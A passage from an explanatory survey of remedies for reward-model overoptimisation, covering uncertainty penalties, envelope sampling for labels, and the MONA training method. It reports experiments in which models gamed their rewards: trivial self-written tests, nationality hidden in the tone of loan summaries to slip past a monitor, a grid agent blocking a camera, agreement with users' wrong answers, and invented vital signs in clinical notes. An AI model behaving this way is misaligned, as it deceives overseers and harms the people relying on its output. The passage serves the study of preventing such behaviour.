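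Yu and colleagues instead estimated uncertainty with one extra network, trained on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. Its predictions are good for familiar answers and bad for strange ones, so its error can serve as the penalty. They trained the network only on school mathematics, then tested it on all three sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

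| Method of choosing | School maths, best result | School maths, 512 answers | Harder maths, best result | Harder maths, 512 answers | Varied reasoning, best result | Varied reasoning, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

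The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty can therefore help by outweighing an inaccurate reward model's scores, without making those scores more accurate. Part of the benefit may also come from favouring the usual format. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place.

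Yu and colleagues prefer this method to distance penalties, which they consider too conservative because such penalties discourage all unusual answers equally. But a penalty for unfamiliarity also discourages original answers. This does little harm in school mathematics, where correct solutions tend to look alike, but would do more for an agent meant to find new ways to earn money.

Larger versions of the extra network predicted the reward model's activations with about half the error of the small ones, but the answers chosen with them were slightly worse. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also predicted the activations for strange answers well, so the penalty no longer distinguished those answers from ordinary ones.

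### Choosing which plans to label

Designers can also correct the value function by having people label more plans and training it on the labels. Which plans they label matters as much as how many. If one in 10,000 of the generator's plans involves forgery, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one. If the value function overrates forgery and the labels don't correct this, optimisation can then make forgery common.

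The usual remedy is to train the generator, collect labels on its new plans, correct the value function, and repeat. Each round needs new labels and another training run. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find the errors before the main training. They use a language model and a judge, which is a second model that scores the language model's outputs. They work out what the language model would produce if they optimised it against the flawed judge. They then sample outputs from that optimised version, giving extra weight to its less likely ones, and have experts label them. They use the labels to correct the judge, then train the original model against the corrected judge.

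Their justification is a limit on how much worse the final model can be than one trained on the true reward:

loss ≤ (β/2) · C · Var(remaining error)

Here β is the optimisation strength, and the variance measures the corrected judge's errors on outputs like those the experts labelled. C is the largest factor by which any output could be more common in the models that training might produce than in the labelled sample. If forgery could make up half of an optimised agent's plans but makes up only 1 in 10,000 of the labelled ones, C is at least 5,000. The proposed sample, called the envelope, makes C as small as possible. The proof assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge both stay close to the original judge, which designers usually can't verify.

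The extra weight for unlikely outputs matters when the judge overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. An agent optimised against its value function might almost always propose forgery and rarely propose padding an invoice. Labels on its typical plans would correct the score for forgery, but the next round of training could then teach the agent to pad invoices instead.

In one experiment, a user told a language model that they believed a wrong answer to a quiz question, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1% of questions before optimisation and 37.7% after. With 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error after optimisation was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the 256 labels were on envelope samples. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 envelope samples, but more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

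In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including those with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. Dandapanthula and colleagues used only eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
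| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope labels prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. The labels and quality ratings came from another language model, not from physicians, so the experiment doesn't show whether physicians would have noticed the same inventions.

Choosing better plans to label doesn't help if the labeller makes the same mistake as the value function. Suppose the people who check the agent's work can't tell its forged notes from real ones. They will label the banknote plan as good every time, so more labels will only reinforce the error. The members of an ensemble trained on these labels will all rate forgery highly, so the penalty for uncertainty disappears too. Farquhar and colleagues argue more generally that overseers can correct bad behaviour after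 it appears only if they can recognise it.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Rohin Shah, therefore looked for a training method that doesn't rely on recognising bad behaviour. They call it MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the reward an action earns now to the value of what follows, which the agent learns from later rewards. In MONA, an overseer supplies the second term, so training favours the action that maximises

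reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer bases approval on how useful they expect the action to be later, without seeing what it leads to. Suppose the agent buys a printing press and later receives money for forged notes. Under ordinary training, that money also reinforces buying the press. Under MONA, the reward for buying the press depends only on how useful the overseer expected a press to be. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to buy a press to forge notes, even if nobody ever discovers the forgery.

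MONA removes the incentive for plans that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. It doesn't stop the agent from forging notes if printing them earns a high reward in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect, as long as designers keep the steps small enough to judge.

In the first of three settings used to compare MONA with ordinary training, a Gemini language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a poor program could pass them. With MONA, it earned less training reward but wrote programs that did better on separate tests it never saw. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced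 the choice of tests.

In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The team constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, and used the tone to decide. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never applied a penalty. When the team changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

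The team thinks the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected this. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push in both boxes and earn 2 points instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each step. Agents trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. This test was the most favourable to MONA because the approval was calculated from how useful each step was to an agent that behaved as intended. With less accurate approval, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to succeed, though some configurations still performed well without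 cheating.

The approval mustn't depend on actual results. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

An overseer can often recognise a good step without being able to think of it, so MONA doesn't limit an agent to human plans. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each step equals the result expected if the expert took over after it. But the agent won't learn a strategy whose value nobody can foresee. They say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. In 2025 they advised against using the method on the systems of the time because they thought monitoring and correcting those systems was still enough.

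### How each remedy would fail

| Remedy | What it costs | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilise over trusted plans | Good plans that people hardly ever propose | Accidents that people also cause, but up to 1/q times as often |
| Select less sharply or stop early | Part of the gain from accurate scores | Scores keep rising while independent ratings fall |
| Penalise uncertainty | Original plans that look unfamiliar | Plans with high scores and small penalties turn out badly |
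| Label the plans that optimisation would favour | Expert time and extra computing | The labels agree with the value function, but different labellers or later events contradict them |
| MONA | Strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee | Approved steps keep leading to poor results |

Designers can record the results of approved steps without training on them. But if they then adjust the approval to match those results, they bring back some of the incentive that MONA removes.

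### What a narrower search leaves out

A generator restricted to familiar plans proposes fewer bad plans that look good, but also fewer original good plans. MIRI acknowledges in its summary of quantilisation that the method reduces both the benefits and the risks of a highly capable agent. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on the stakes and on how well it excludes the bad plans without excluding the good ones.

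Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, an unrestricted agent carries out 50 original good plans that gain $20 each and two plans that only look good and cost $1,000 each.

| Restriction | Gain from original plans | Loss from counterfeits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Excludes 90% of both | $100 | $200 | −$100 |
| Excludes half of the original plans and 90% of the counterfeits | $500 | $200 | +$300 |
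| Excludes all of both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A restriction that blocks good and counterfeit plans at the same rate reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, so the agent would do better to avoid unusual plans altogether. If a counterfeit cost only $100, the unrestricted agent would gain $800, and the same restriction would reduce that gain by $720.

Turner thinks an agent that leaves parts of the search space unexplored is simply planning efficiently. The pessimist in the LessWrong exchange replied that the plans an agent skips to save effort won't happen to be the harmful ones. The experiments give each of them some support. Couso Coddou and colleagues found that keeping a robot's proposals close to its training data usually improved its performance, because its world model was more reliable near that data. Yu and colleagues likewise found that unfamiliar answers with high scores were often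 wrong. When errors come from unfamiliarity, restricting a search to familiar plans can exclude more bad plans than good ones, even if nobody has listed the bad ones.

Unfamiliarity is a poor way to detect a counterfeit plan that consists of ordinary steps, as forgery does in a printing shop. The restriction then needs other information about which plans are bad, such as labels from people who can recognise a forged note. A value function corrected with such labels can give forgery a low score without lowering the scores of unusual honest plans, so the generator can keep proposing both kinds of plan.
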